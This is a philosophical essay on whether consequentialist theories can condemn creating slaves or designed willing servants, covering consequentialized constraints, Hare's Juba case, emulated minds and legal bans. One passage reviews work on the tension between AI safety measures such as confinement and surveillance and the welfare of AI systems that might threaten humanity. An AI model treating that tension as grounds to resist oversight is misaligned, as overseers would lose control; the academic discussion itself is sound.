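The ranking also doesn't give the prohibition that deontologists have in mind. Suppose two slavers will each create and hold a slave unless the makers create and hold one. Two enslavements are worse than one, so on this ranking the makers must create and hold the slave. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, explains why giving the wrong extra weight cannot help. Counting murder as worse than death can explain why Franz may not murder one person to prevent two deaths, but not why he may not murder one person to prevent two murders, since the extra weight then applies on both sides.

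A consequentialist might reply that murders by Franz are especially bad. But then his friends Hans and Jens would both have to commit murder if that would stop Franz from murdering, even though they are under the same constraint against murder as he is.

Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that a deontologist need not give each agent a special concern with their own acts. As Portmore (2021) describes this approach in *Consequentializing Constraints*, everyone could give priority to minimising the promises that anybody breaks in order to prevent other broken promises. Applied to slavery, the approach would count enslaving one being to prevent two enslavements as worse than those two enslavements, so the makers should refrain. But suppose two other people are each about to enslave someone to prevent other enslavements, and the makers can stop both by enslaving one being themselves.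 If the theory simply minimises preventive enslavements, it requires the makers to enslave that being.

### A penalty relative to the agent and the time

The best-known solution is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Portmore (2007) explains the general method in *Consequentializing moral theories*. Whatever is relevant to whether acts are right in another moral theory becomes relevant to how outcomes rank. Philosophers call this *consequentializing* the theory.

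Suppose that in each agent's ranking, an enslavement the agent commits now counts as −1,000 and one that anybody else commits counts as −10, on top of the effects on welfare. If A creates and holds a slave, B and C will each give up a plan to do the same.

| Whose ranking | A enslaves one being | B and C enslave one each |
|---|---|---|
| A's | −1,000 | −20 |
| B's | −10 | −1,010 |
| A bystander's | −10 | −20 |

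The theory reproduces the constraint because it implies that A should refrain, even though a bystander should hope that A goes ahead. The same holds for anyone else in A's position, so the theory does not single anyone out as Franz's special badness did.

With these figures, the constraint no longer holds if A could prevent more than a hundred enslavements by others. Portmore accepts such limits, and suggests that a person may commit one murder to prevent hundreds by other people or dozens of their own later. Someone who wants an absolute prohibition can make the agent's own present enslavements outweigh everything else. Portmore mentions this possibility but finds it implausible.

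The penalty for enslaving must also be relative to time, so that the ranking of outcomes gives special weight to what the agent does now. Frances Kamm describes a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body on top of it. If his only duty were to minimise the number of people he kills, he should shoot. Similarly, someone who has set machines to create and hold two slaves might have to enslave a third being to stop the machines. A time-relative ranking forbids both the shooting and the third enslavement. Portmore reaches the same verdict by a different route, saying that the bomber has already treated the five as mere means and now faces that choice only about the sixth. Suppose instead that someone will create two slaves next year unless they create one today, but could refrain both times. Portmore thinks they should refrain both times.

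Even with these penalties, a theory with a single ranking permits both None and Free only if the two are tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that ranks outcomes in two ways, first by the welfare of everyone except the agent, and second by total welfare with the agent's own counted ten times. On this theory, an act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. If we treat the existing people as the agent and apply the penalty of 1,000 in both rankings, the results for the unwilling case are as follows.

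| Option | Welfare of others, with penalty | Total with the agent's welfare × 10, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 20 − 1,000 = −980 | 20 + 300 − 1,000 = −680 |
| Free | 70 | 70 − 100 = −30 |

Hold is wrong because None is better on both rankings. Free and None are both permissible because Free is better than None on the first ranking and worse on the second. A single minimum standard could not produce this verdict, and the theory gives the same verdict in the willing case. The Encyclopedia entry acknowledges that the multiplier of ten is arbitrary.

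The theory also gives some verdicts that a critic of servitude will not want. Creating a willing servant that is free to leave incurs no penalty, and it scores 60 on the first ranking and 60 + 300 = 360 on the second. Both scores are better than None, so the makers must create it. To prevent this, the theory needs a second penalty for designing someone to serve. It may need a third for the bank that lends money to slave-makers, since the bank's ranking counts the slavery as someone else's act and subtracts only 10 for it. Raising that 10 above 50 would rule out the loan in the unwilling case, but it would again make it wrong for enslaved parents to have children. Consequentialists can keep adding penalties until the theory gives the right verdicts, but they must first know which verdicts are right.

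The approach does have one advantage over an ordinary constraint, which is that it can guide makers even if there is no fact about whether a particular willing servant is a slave. Portmore compares this to the case of a woman who said "I promise to vote for Candidate X" when she was so drunk that it is indeterminate whether she made a promise. A rule against breaking promises seems to leave it indeterminate whether she may vote for someone else. But if she should aim, among other things, to have definitely broken no promise, she can weigh that aim against the good of electing a better candidate. Makers could likewise weigh the aim of definitely not enslaving anyone against the good their servant would do.

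### Whether this is still consequentialism

Schroeder doubts that a theory with a ranking for each agent keeps the appeal of consequentialism. Many people find it compelling that doing what will have the best results is always permissible. The new theory replaces this with the claim that A may do what is "good relative to" A. This technical phrase does not mean good for A, since keeping a promise may be good relative to A but bad for A. Schroeder compares this to a theory on which everyone should bring about what is most "orange relative to" them. Nobody would find that theory compelling, even though it has the same structure and could give the same verdicts.

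One answer is that an outcome is better relative to someone if it is fitting for that person to prefer it. Parents, for example, may prefer their own child's safety to that of a stranger's child. Schroeder replies that an outcome would then presumably be better in the ordinary sense if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. If A enslaving one being is better in the ordinary sense than B and C enslaving two, it must be fitting for A to prefer this too, but the constraint requires A to prefer the opposite. A defender could avoid the contradiction by saying that the better outcome is the one an impartial bystander should prefer. That seems reasonable, but the defender then concedes that A may have to choose the worse outcome.

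Brown argues that such theories are not consequentialist, because consequentialism tells everyone to maximise the same thing. Someone might reply that everyone could share the goal of not enslaving anyone themselves, just as two runners in a race share the goal of winning even though different results would satisfy them. Brown answers that this does not pick out a single good. To guide choices, the theory must rank A's outcomes for A and B's outcomes for B. But how it ranks A's position in one outcome against B's in another makes no difference to anyone's duties, so many different rankings would fit the theory equally well.

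Brown is right if the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on who performs the act. Portmore uses the word "consequentialism" more broadly, for any theory on which the rightness of acts depends on a ranking of what they would bring about. Dreier thinks the distinction between consequentialist and other theories is empty, because a theory and its consequentialist copy differ only as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can also restate utilitarianism in Kantian terms, by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. That would turn utilitarianism into a kind of Kantianism, but it would not show that Kantians were right about slavery.

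Some consequentialists will not want to match the constraint anyway. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that constraints conflict with acting in everyone's interest. For example, suppose slavers will seize two of three villagers at random unless A enslaves one of them at random. Enslaving one would lower each villager's risk from two in three to one in three, so all of them have reason to want A to do it, but the constraint forbids it. A deontologist can reply that A still needs their consent, but if nobody can ask them, A would then have to leave each of them in greater danger.

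### Whether the copy explains anything

*Deontology for Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post by Alicorn, describes a "consequentialist doppelganger", which is made by asking what the world would look like if you followed some other theory, then saying that you ought to bring that world about. The doppelganger permits and forbids the same acts as the original theory. Alicorn compares it to defining animals with kidneys as animals with spines. Even if every animal with one has the other, a rabbit's spine is not what makes it an animal with kidneys. Likewise, a deontologist who says that lying is wrong may be thinking that people have a right to the truth, not that a world with fewer lies would rank higher.

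The same is true of slavery. The being's claim to be free explains why its makers may not hold it as a slave, whereas a ranking of outcomes that subtracts 1,000 for doing so still needs a reason for the subtraction. W. D. Ross made a similar objection about promises. He argued that even if broken promises are bad, we should think so only because breaking them is wrong.

Earnest defenders of consequentializing, as the Encyclopedia entry calls them, think Ross has the explanation backwards. In their view, people act to make the world go one way rather than another, so their reasons for acting should come from their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. These defenders also argue that giving special weight to one's own acts isn't arbitrary, since everyone agrees that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

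Christopher Howard objects that this explains the constraint by the agent's wish to avoid doing wrong, when the explanation should depend on the victim. Stephen Emet's *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* makes a related case, concluding that such restrictions cannot fit within a theory that bases all reasons for action on value.

Portmore answers with a theory called Kantsequentialism. It starts from the value of persons, which gives us a duty to respect those who exist rather than a duty to create as many as possible. The duty to respect people gives us the aim of not treating them as mere means. That aim determines which outcomes we should prefer, and those preferences determine which acts are right. The explanation of why enslavement is wrong therefore starts with the victim's value as a person, although it also involves the agent's preferences.

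To show that the point of Kantsequentialism is not to avoid personal guilt, Portmore imagines that you have given Valentino a double dose of slow poison, while Yasmin has given single doses to Vladimir and Vasily. You have enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone who cared most about not being a murderer would save Valentino, but Kantsequentialism can require you to save Vladimir and Vasily.

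This is a good answer to Howard, but it reintroduces the Kantian reason. The slave's standing as a person explains why enslavement is wrong, and the ranking of outcomes only reflects that. A consequentialist who accepts this can say why enslaving wrongs the slave, though only by agreeing with the Kantian about what persons are owed.

Kantsequentialism also faces the Kantian's difficulty about creation. For Portmore, using people without their consent treats them as mere means if they can reasonably refuse, and they can reasonably refuse if their reasons against it are at least as strong as anyone else's reasons for it. Once the unwilling slave exists, it can reasonably refuse, because it loses 50 by being held and the existing people gain only 40. Before it exists, however, the alternative may be that it never lives. If its life would be worth living, it has no such loss to weigh against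 the makers' gain, and Kantsequentialism needs some further reason to condemn creating it, just as Kavka's rule did.

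## Rules and policies a consequentialist would adopt

Consequentialists who do not want to add penalties to their ranking of outcomes can oppose slavery in another way. They can judge rules, laws and habits of thought by their effects, and then keep to the best ones even when a single breach looks beneficial. Always stopping at red lights, for example, takes a little extra time on empty roads, but it may save more lives than stopping only when it seems necessary, because drivers sometimes misjudge whether a road is empty. The same reasoning might justify a rule against slavery, including the enslavement of beings created for that purpose.

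*Utilitarianism and Justice*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, presents a well-known objection to keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. Suppose a rule forbids a type of act because two hundred acts of that type did less good than the alternatives, but in the next case the act would do more good. Something about the circumstances must make this case different, so a rule with an exception for those circumstances would be better, because it gives the right answer in all 201 cases. Anyone who still insists on the old rule is worshipping rules for their own sake. By this reasoning, a utilitarian should prefer "never enslave anyone, except a being that is content to be a slave" to "never enslave anyone".

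People may misapply an exception that permits creating willing servants. Suppose each correct use of the exception produces a willing servant with a welfare of 60 and a gain of 30 for others, as in the worked example, while each mistaken use produces a miserable slave with a welfare of −300 and the same gain for others. The exception then does more harm than good if more than a quarter of its uses are mistaken. Slave-owners have often said that their slaves were contented, and the people who decide whether the exception applies will usually be those who profit from it. Whether a utilitarian should accept the exception therefore depends on how often people would misapply it.

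### Juba and Camaica

The best-known argument from those facts is by R. M. Hare, a utilitarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he became a prisoner of war when Singapore fell in 1942, and his captors forced him to work with other officers on the railway from Siam into Burma. His *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) answers the objection that utilitarianism could in some circumstances recommend keeping slavery.

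*Slaves and Citizens* (Clark 1985) summarises a case Hare imagined, in which a benevolent elite in a land called Juba runs slave plantations for the good of everyone and allows no cruel or unusual punishments. The people of Camaica, a neighbouring island, are free but poor because their government is inefficient, and they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Hare admitted it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. But he thought such a place was unlikely ever to exist, given human nature. Real masters would not treat their slaves humanely, and their moral sense would gradually decay until the damage cancelled out any advantages of the system. For Hare, slavery is wrong because in practice it would generally increase misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights.

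Hare accepted that this makes the case against slavery depend on history. *Slavery and Utilitarianism* (natcphd 2013), an internet forum thread, quotes him as writing that a utilitarian "cannot reason a priori" that slavery is wrong whatever the facts. One contributor thinks the facts are obvious, because masters use force to get what they could not get by bargaining, and if they gained more than their slaves lost, they could simply pay for the work. But a master may use force just because it is cheaper for him than paying. Another contributor argues more convincingly that abolition loses little of value, since employers will still hire people for any work that is worth more than its unpleasantness, and only the work that is not worth it will stop.

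Abolition can still be expensive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Three Philosophers on Slavery*, a handout that draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, describes the aftermath of Britain's 1833 emancipation act. Within seven years, free labour was clearly producing a much smaller surplus than slave labour had. Plantations went bankrupt, and many people called for a return to slavery. Mill, a utilitarian, opposed them by asking how many luxuries were worth the labour of producing them. This was a good utilitarian answer because owners had obtained the larger surplus partly by working people to death, but it would not apply if the workers loved the work.

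### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare also explained why slavery in Juba still seems wrong to people who accept all the details of his story. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life, people rely on settled attitudes and principles, because they cannot always calculate consequences and would often do it badly. When they have time to reflect, they can ask which attitudes are best for people to have in the world as it is. One of these is a deep abhorrence of slavery. People who have it will feel it when they hear about Juba, and Hare would not want them to lose it, although he thought it leads them to a false judgement in this imaginary case.

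Clark's account of Hare's definition of slavery suggests the criticism that, for Hare, what makes someone a slave is different from what makes her slavery wrong. Hare defines a slave as someone whose only rights, if she has any, come from laws she has no part in making, and who has no right of appeal against her owner. This definition concerns her legal position and does not mention misery. Clark cites Herbert Spencer and Robert Nozick, who both compared the subjects of a state to slaves. In Nozick's story, a master treats his slave more and more kindly, lets him work in the city for wages, and finally hands over his powers to a vote among all his slaves. Nozick asked which of these changes ended the slavery. The kinder treatment does not seem to have ended it, and kinder treatment is most of what distinguishes Juba from an ordinary plantation.

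Hare could reply that the legal position matters because of its consequences. A woman with no right of appeal depends entirely on her owner's goodwill, and owners die, lose money and change their minds. This strong reply also applies to designed servants. The owner of a contented laundry robot may have no use for it once disposable clothes become cheap. Its makers could protect it by giving it a right of appeal against its owner, but then it would no longer be a slave by Hare's definition.

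Juba also differs from the cases in this report because its slaves already exist. The Camaicans who want to move there would be better off as slaves than they are in poverty, but a being created for servitude has no earlier poverty to escape. Hare's admission about Juba therefore does not commit him to accepting the creation of slaves, though the total view can lead to that conclusion through a different argument.

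### What a designer could change

In 2014 Mark Gubrud, a contributor to the same forum, asked whether utilitarians would accept slavery if drugs, surgery or genetic engineering made the slaves happy. Hare's argument relies on the misery and resentment of slaves and on the cruelty and moral corruption of masters, and a designer has much more control over the slaves than over the masters.

An argument against slavery that rests on the misery and resentment it causes would not apply to a servant designed to be willing. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes the same weakness in a utilitarian argument against killing. If killing is wrong only because of its side effects on other people, it is not wrong when nobody suffers those effects or when someone can neutralise them. Frey notes that critics usually have to invent bizarre cases to make this point. They would not have to do so for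 a firm that designed its servants' desires, since the firm would design the servants not to feel resentment.

However, removing a servant's resentment would also remove evidence that it was suffering. Slaves who ran away, rebelled or wrote about their lives gave other people good reason to think slavery was making them miserable. If a servant's designers made a mistake that left it miserable, and they had also removed its tendency to complain, people might never find out.

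Designing a servant to want to work removes only some of the masters' cruelty. Its owner has no need to whip it, but owners have also kept slaves for reasons other than their work. In a passage that natcphd quotes, Mill wrote that slavery's supporters in the American South valued it far more for prestige and political power than for what it produced. Someone who enjoys being a master may enjoy it just as much when the slave is willing.

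Moral corruption is the hardest of these to remove, because the maker designs the servant but not the people who buy it. A servant that never objects might even make the corruption worse, because its owner has less to remind him that it has interests of its own. Petersen answered that a robot shaped like a laundry bin would not teach anyone to expect servility from humans, but that is less reassuring about how its owner will treat other robots.

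Hare defended a practice that would need similar self-control. He and the philosopher Gary Varner argued that people could raise animals humanely for food, treating them with respect while regarding them as replaceable. Delon argues in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that their case fails on its own terms, and that two-level thinking instead supports alternatives to animal farming. Servants raise a similar difficulty, because it is hard to keep a habit of respecting someone along with a habit of replacing them when a better model arrives. A consequentialist who recommends habits has to consider whether people can keep both.

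### Whether emulated minds would be docile slaves

Hanson and another economist, Bryan Caplan, have debated what owners would do with minds they could copy. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Caplan thinks a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality.

He gives several reasons. Most people would not see ems as human, and their laws would not treat them as human. Humans would choose which brains to copy, and without moral or legal barriers they would choose docile ones. Not knowing how much each worker could do ordinarily gives employers a selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves. With ems, they could find out by making a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death incentives, and seeing what they achieved. They could then threaten every other copy with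 terrible pain unless it achieved as much. As the economy grew, treating ems well would cost more and more, and docile workers would be unlikely to rebel.

Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery* that slavery is more wasteful for some kinds of work than for others. Threats of pain may have raised output on plantations, where the work was simple and easy to monitor. But most jobs in an advanced economy need attention, judgement and creativity, and slavery weakens people's motivation to provide these. An owner who wants a return on a worker can usually get it through debt instead. Hanson also doubts that employers would want docility. In personality studies, docility correlates with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, and with agreeableness, which may make them more productive.

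Caplan's counterexample was the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists. Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* reports that Caplan called this case "powerful" while granting that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. The example shows that people can do brilliant work under threat, but not that they do more of it than free people would.

They also disagree about how the em economy would begin. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first ems would be successful people who volunteered because they expected decent treatment. Slavery would be illegal when they volunteered, but he admits he cannot promise attitudes will stay the same. If slavery became legal and even one productive em were a slave, copies of it could fill a whole sector of the economy.

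An anonymous comment under *The Future of Slavery* adds that if competition drove ems' wages down to 0.1% above the cost of running them, an owner who spent that 0.1% on supervision would make no profit. The commenter then suggests that an owner could avoid this by raising one em under harsh punishment and copying it. Every copy would begin life afraid, and the cost of frightening the original would be spread over all of them.

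Hanson seems to have the better argument about complex work, provided that workers have roughly human motives. An em's motives come from the person whose brain it copies, so employers could select them but not design them. Makers who could design motives would avoid the problem Hanson relies on, since a willing servant would be attentive without threats. It would also have no wish to leave, so its makers would gain little by holding it. Caplan's slaves, by contrast, are docile but not content, because pain is what makes them work. If ems are conscious, this is the kind of misery Hare had in mind. Caplan thinks they would not be conscious and that the outcome would therefore be excellent for humans.

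A rule against slavery would have only small downsides if Hanson is right, and a utilitarian would have no excuse for not adopting it. If Caplan is right and ems are conscious, the rule would have larger downsides but prevent far more misery, and people would face constant pressure to abandon it.

Hanson's point about debt also matters because rules affect what makers choose to create. If the makers of the unwilling being had to free it and bear the cost, they would probably create no one, which gives a total utilitarian a reason to allow slavery. But the freed being could repay its makers and still do better than it would as a slave. A law that forbade holding it but allowed limited repayment would let it pay for itself, as Hanson's principle requires, and would give the makers a reason to create it. Freeing the being also produces more total welfare than holding it, so even total utilitarians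 should prefer this law, as long as they can keep the debt from becoming a new form of ownership.

### Mistakes about many copies

Petersen warned that people who stand to gain from cheap labour should distrust their own arguments. They should also distrust their judgements about the servants' welfare. A firm that sells servants will profit if its customers believe the servants are happy, and its own staff will want to believe it too. Asking the servants may not help, because a servant trained to express contentment will do so whether or not it is content.

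Copying makes mistakes about a servant's welfare more serious, but it does not lower the expected total per servant. Suppose a new servant has a 90% chance of a welfare of 60 and a 10% chance of being miserable, at −300, while other people gain 30 in either case. The expected total is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 270 = 54. If the makers produce a million copies, the expected total for each is still 54, so someone who cares only about expected welfare will not be deterred by the chance that all million are miserable.

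Checking whether a servant would be miserable is worth more when the servant will be copied. A perfect test would let the makers avoid creating a miserable servant, which would save 27 units on average for a single servant and 27 million for a million copies. Makers who produced many different servants, each with its own chance of misery, could learn from the first few failures, but makers of copies might be wrong about all of them at once. This supports a rule that nobody should copy a servant widely until independent people have studied its welfare. It would support a permanent ban only if there were no way to find out whether the servant would be miserable.

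### Caution when moral theories disagree

Makers may be sure of the facts about welfare but unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose the directors of a firm find the total view most plausible, but think there is some chance that making a willing servant gravely wrongs it. A common proposal is to weight each theory's verdict by the probability that the theory is true and by how much is at stake if it is. Suppose that not making the servant loses 90 points of welfare according to the total view, and that the wrong would be as bad as losing 1,000. Under this proposal, the directors should refrain if they think the probability that making the servant wrongs it is above about 8%.

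The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. Deontologists do not usually measure wrongs in points of welfare, and if they regard a constraint as absolute, even a tiny chance that they are right would settle every decision. On the total view, refraining also loses a great deal of happiness. The directors therefore have some reason not to create willing servants, but no reliable way to tell how strong that reason is.

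Utilitarians, deontologists and republicans could all accept a rule that nobody may *hold* a willing servant. In Petersen's best case, the servant never wants to leave, so leaving it free to go makes the outcome no worse on the utilitarian theories. Doing so also removes the feature that deontologists and republicans object to most.

That agreement is harder to reach if the being could do serious damage after it left. Bradley and Saad argue that if an artificial system deserves moral consideration, it would be extremely difficult to keep it from threatening humanity without mistreating it. Not creating such systems would avoid the problem, but they think this may be unrealistic or possible only briefly, so they also suggest ways to reduce the mistreatment. Long, Sebo and Sims (2025), in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, find a moderately strong conflict, because safety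 measures such as confinement, surveillance and alteration would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans. They recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare, and preparing for cases where there are none.

A laundry robot with modest abilities might be quite safe to release, and neither paper shows that every artificial servant would be dangerous. But the papers do suggest that makers of more capable servants should decide beforehand whether they could safely release them, and should not create them if they could not. Otherwise, the makers may create a being that they then have good reason to keep captive.

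### Whether the law should ban making servants

A moral rule need not be a law. Chomanski (2023) argues in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* that the criminal law should generally permit people to make artificial servants, even though making them may well be wrong. He means servants who want above all to serve, can overcome this desire only with great effort, and get enormous satisfaction from their work.

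Chomanski compares programmers who design a servant to a professor who wants a brilliant student to carry on his research, and so hides other good careers from her until she wants only to be a philosopher. The professor has manipulated her, but it would be outrageous for someone to kidnap him and lock him in a closet as punishment. Chomanski thinks it would be just as excessive for the state to punish him, since the state also relies on force. A violent response might be justified if the professor had put a mind-control pill in her water. But the pill would override a mind that had developed independently of him, whereas the programmers have no earlier mind to override.

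In another case, a couple have a son only so that he will work on their farm. They raise him to be obedient and to enjoy farm work, though they would reluctantly let him leave. Chomanski thinks nobody should punish them, even if they produced the same character by genetic engineering, and even if the boy has a right to a more open future. Similarly, the United Nations gives children a right to free expression, but nobody expects the state to punish parents who tell a child to be quiet and do her homework.

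He makes a possible exception for extreme servility, such as a butler who would die to spare his owner a trivial loss, but he doubts that legislators could draw a sensible line. If they banned designing a servant that would sacrifice itself to prevent a 1% loss in its owner's welfare, they would also have to decide whether to ban one that would do so to prevent a 10% or 50% loss. He suggests a deliberately vague law against designing beings with a "grossly inadequate" degree of self-respect, which communities could interpret differently. For less extreme cases, he prefers peaceful pressure, such as withdrawing public money or refusing to do business with the makers.

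These comparisons are persuasive about prison, but less so about regulation. Chomanski considers a milder penalty, forbidding the professor to advise students, and objects that force must still back it up if the professor disobeys. But force also backs up a medical board's decision to take away a doctor's licence, which few people think excessive. The professor also misleads only one student, while a manufacturer might make a million servants from one design. A consequentialist has reason to treat these cases differently, because an inspection that would be too intrusive for one farming family could be justified for a factory.

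Chomanski's argument also does not defend keeping servants against their will. The farmer's son is free to leave, and nobody would think it excessive for the police to intervene if his parents locked him in the barn. The state could therefore let people make willing servants while punishing anyone who stopped a servant from leaving.

### How near such a rule comes to a prohibition

In everyday life, a rule that people adopt for its effects can be as firm as a constraint. Someone who abhors slavery, as Hare recommends, will not enslave one being even to stop two slavers from enslaving one each. A utilitarian can approve of this refusal, because people who say they must enslave someone to prevent a greater evil are usually mistaken or lying. The rule produces this refusal without giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes.

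But the rule is only as firm as the facts that support it. If a real Juba appeared and lasted, Hare's reflective utilitarian would have to consider leaving its slavery alone. Keeping the rule in an exceptional case is also awkward. The University of Maryland notes point out that if a prosecutor frames an innocent man, Hare's theory may imply that the prosecutor did the right thing, even though a good prosecutor would never have done it. The notes suggest avoiding this by judging acts by the character they express, and judging only the character by its effects. On that version, someone who enslaves a being for a real benefit to the world still acts wrongly if a willingness to do such things is a harmful trait.

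The rule covers some cases better than the penalties did. It can forbid makers, buyers and lenders from taking part in enslavement. It need not condemn enslaved parents for having children, because condemning them would do no good. It can also forbid Kavka's couple from signing their contract, because a law that excused people who had made themselves unable to free a slave would encourage others to do the same. The rule is weakest where the servant is willing and free to leave. There it supports delay and careful study, but a critic such as Bales, who objects to the design itself, would still object if the study found that every servant was happy.

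The rule differs most from a prohibition in how it would be justified to the victim. Frey reports that the utilitarian explanation of why killing is wrong strikes many people as odd because it does not seem to be about the person who dies. Hare's explanation of why slavery is wrong is better in this respect when the slave is miserable, since the misery is her own. But if a slave in Juba lives comfortably and wants to leave, an owner who frees her because slavery usually causes misery is responding to what happens to other slaves. natcphd finds another argument in Hare, that slavery is wrong because it treats the equal interests of slaves and free people unequally. This is closer to a complaint that she could make for herself. But Juba's elite manage the plantations for the good of all, so they could count her interests equally and still decide to keep her.

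## What the dispute shows about arguing over moral theories

Hare admitted that it would be right to leave slavery alone in Juba, and many critics would think that admission enough to refute his theory. The same kind of argument about creating slaves has three steps:

1. If consequentialism is true, it is sometimes permissible to create a slave.
2. It is never permissible to create a slave.
3. So consequentialism is false.

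The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. *Objections to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, discusses arguments of this kind. In its main example, a doctor could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man who came in for a check-up and transplanting his organs. Utilitarianism seems to imply that the doctor should kill him, which most people find monstrous.

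As it stands, the argument about slaves has two doubtful premises: that consequentialism permits creating slaves, and that creating a slave is always wrong. Enslaved parents create a slave when they have a child, and few people would say that they always act wrongly. The critic should therefore claim only that it is wrong to create someone in order to profit from enslaving them. But not every form of consequentialism permits this. A consequentialist who thinks no amount of welfare can make up for an enslavement will never permit anyone to create a slave for profit. The critic has to name a particular theory, such as the total view, and can refute at most that theory.

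Defenders have to be equally careful. Suppose a critic objects that the total view counts the unwilling slave's welfare of 20 as a reason to create the slave, and a utilitarian replies that many utilitarians give no weight to the welfare of people who would not otherwise exist. The reply is true, but it doesn't help the total view. *Objections to Utilitarianism* recommends pointing out that different versions of utilitarianism are open to different objections, but doing so is fair only if the defender then keeps to one version. Someone who uses Horton's theory to condemn Hold and the total view to condemn creating only the miserable Ella has not found a theory that gets both cases right.

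### Which belief to give up

A valid argument can also be used in reverse. Someone convinced of the total view can conclude that creating a slave must sometimes be permissible, since the theory permits it. Hurley and Weinberg reverse one of Parfit's arguments in this way. If the only reasons are reasons to bring about better outcomes, the fourteen-year-old does not wrong her child. Parfit took this as a difficulty for the belief that she does, whereas Hurley and Weinberg take it as evidence that there are other kinds of reason.

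Three claims cannot all be true together: that a moral theory is true, that it permits an act, and that the act is wrong. A consistent person's confidence in them can therefore add up to at most 200%. Someone who is 95% sure that an act is wrong, and 90% sure that the total view permits it, can be at most 15% sure of the total view. If they are only 60% sure that the act is wrong, they can be up to 50% sure of the total view.

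The choice of case therefore matters a great deal, and the cases most often discussed are not the best ones for the critic. Most people are very sure that it is wrong to create the unwilling being and hold it, but in the worked example the total view also counts this as wrong, because the makers could have left the being free. Nearly every utilitarian theory permits creating a willing servant that may leave whenever it likes, but people are much less sure that this is wrong, and some deny that the servant is a slave.

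The critic needs a case in which a theory clearly permits or requires an act and the act is clearly wrong. One is the bank that lends money to makers whom nobody can stop from holding their slave. A better one is a slave who already exists and whose labour is worth more than 40 to others. On the total view and all the person-affecting theories, the owner should then keep the slave, and hardly anyone doubts that this is wrong. However, this case has nothing to do with creation, since it would be the same if the slave had been captured.

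The strongest objection to these theories is thus the old one about ordinary slavery. The creation cases add a difficulty specific to the total view, which can make it a duty to create a slave and counts the slave's own life as one of the reasons to do so.

### What each reply costs

A utilitarian can accept that creating such beings is permissible. *Objections to Utilitarianism* suggests softening this conclusion by arguing that the case for utilitarianism is strong and that other theories have worse problems elsewhere. The conclusion is fairly easy to accept when the servant is contented and free to leave, and Petersen came to think it should be accepted in that case. It is very hard to accept for an unwilling slave, because few premises in any argument for utilitarianism are as certain as the judgement that an owner may not hold a slave just because enough people profit.

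A utilitarian who accepts creating beings designed to be enslaved must also accept killing a healthy patient and framing an innocent man. These are hardly separate objections to the theory, because all three conclusions follow from letting a large enough sum of benefits outweigh what happens to one person. Someone who has accepted one of them concedes little more by accepting the others, so a critic who collects twenty such cases does not have twenty independent pieces of evidence.

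Another reply is to deny that the theory has this implication. The chapter points out that sensible utilitarians know how often people misjudge consequences, and so follow common moral rules in all but exceptional circumstances. This is a good answer to the claim that utilitarians would bring back plantation slavery. But like Hare's answer, it depends on the facts, and the chapter concedes that an outlandish imaginary case may need a different response.

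A consequentialist can avoid that dependence by revising the theory to add a penalty for each enslavement, but this gives up an argument against deontologists that the chapter calls the pluralist's dilemma. If a constraint always outweighs welfare, the deontologist's theory is too extreme. If enough welfare can outweigh the constraint, the deontologist has to say how much, and any figure looks arbitrary. A consequentialist who subtracts 100 for each enslavement likewise has to explain why the penalty is not 90 or 1,000. The chapter acknowledges in a note that even utilitarians may face this dilemma if they count several different goods as parts of welfare.

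A plain utilitarian avoids the dilemma by counting only one thing, but must then accept whatever the sum permits. Someone who revises the theory to fit the verdict about slavery gives up some of the simplicity that made it attractive. The revision may well be worth it, but it is inconsistent to praise utilitarianism for its simplicity and then defend a version with three separate penalties.

### The word "slave"

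The argument can also go wrong if the meaning of "slave" changes partway through. Almost everybody agrees that creating slaves for profit is wrong when they picture a slave as someone forced to work by an owner. Nearly every utilitarian theory permits creating willing servants. If a critic calls those servants slaves, the theories seem to permit something that almost everybody condemns, although the people condemning it were picturing forced labor. This is why Petersen thinks that calling robot servitude slavery begs the question.

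Describing the same beings as "volunteers" or "helpers who love their work" can also beg the question, because it assumes that wanting to serve makes service acceptable, which Bales and Schwitzgebel deny. Petersen's definition of slavery, which requires force, has some of the same effect.

One remedy is to describe the case without the disputed word. The makers own a being they designed to want to do their laundry, and they would stop it from leaving if it tried. Readers who become unsure that this is wrong learn that their objection depended largely on the word, while those who still think it is wrong have a judgement about ownership and control.

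*All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, a blog post, claims that many judgements against utilitarianism are reactions of this kind. It asks readers to suppose that abusing one's spouse was the right thing to do, and then to say whether one should do it. Given the supposition, the answer has to be yes, but that is very hard to say. The example shows that a horrible word can make people resist an answer that follows from what they have supposed, but not that this has happened in the case of slavery, where people often make the same judgement when the wording changes.

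### Imagining a happy slave

Changing the words may not be enough, because people also bring their knowledge of real slavery to an imaginary case. Readers can accept a philosopher's stipulation that the slave's life is worth living and still picture whips and auctions. Their verdict may then be correct about the slavery they picture but provide no evidence about the case the philosopher described.

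A writer on the economics site Econlib goes further. He says that when critics describe slavery or war and stipulate that it increases total happiness, the example only shows how unhappy such a thing would almost certainly make the world, which strengthens his support for utilitarianism. This is a reasonable reply to someone proposing a real institution, but it doesn't answer the thought experiment, which asks whether slavery or war would be right if it did increase total happiness.

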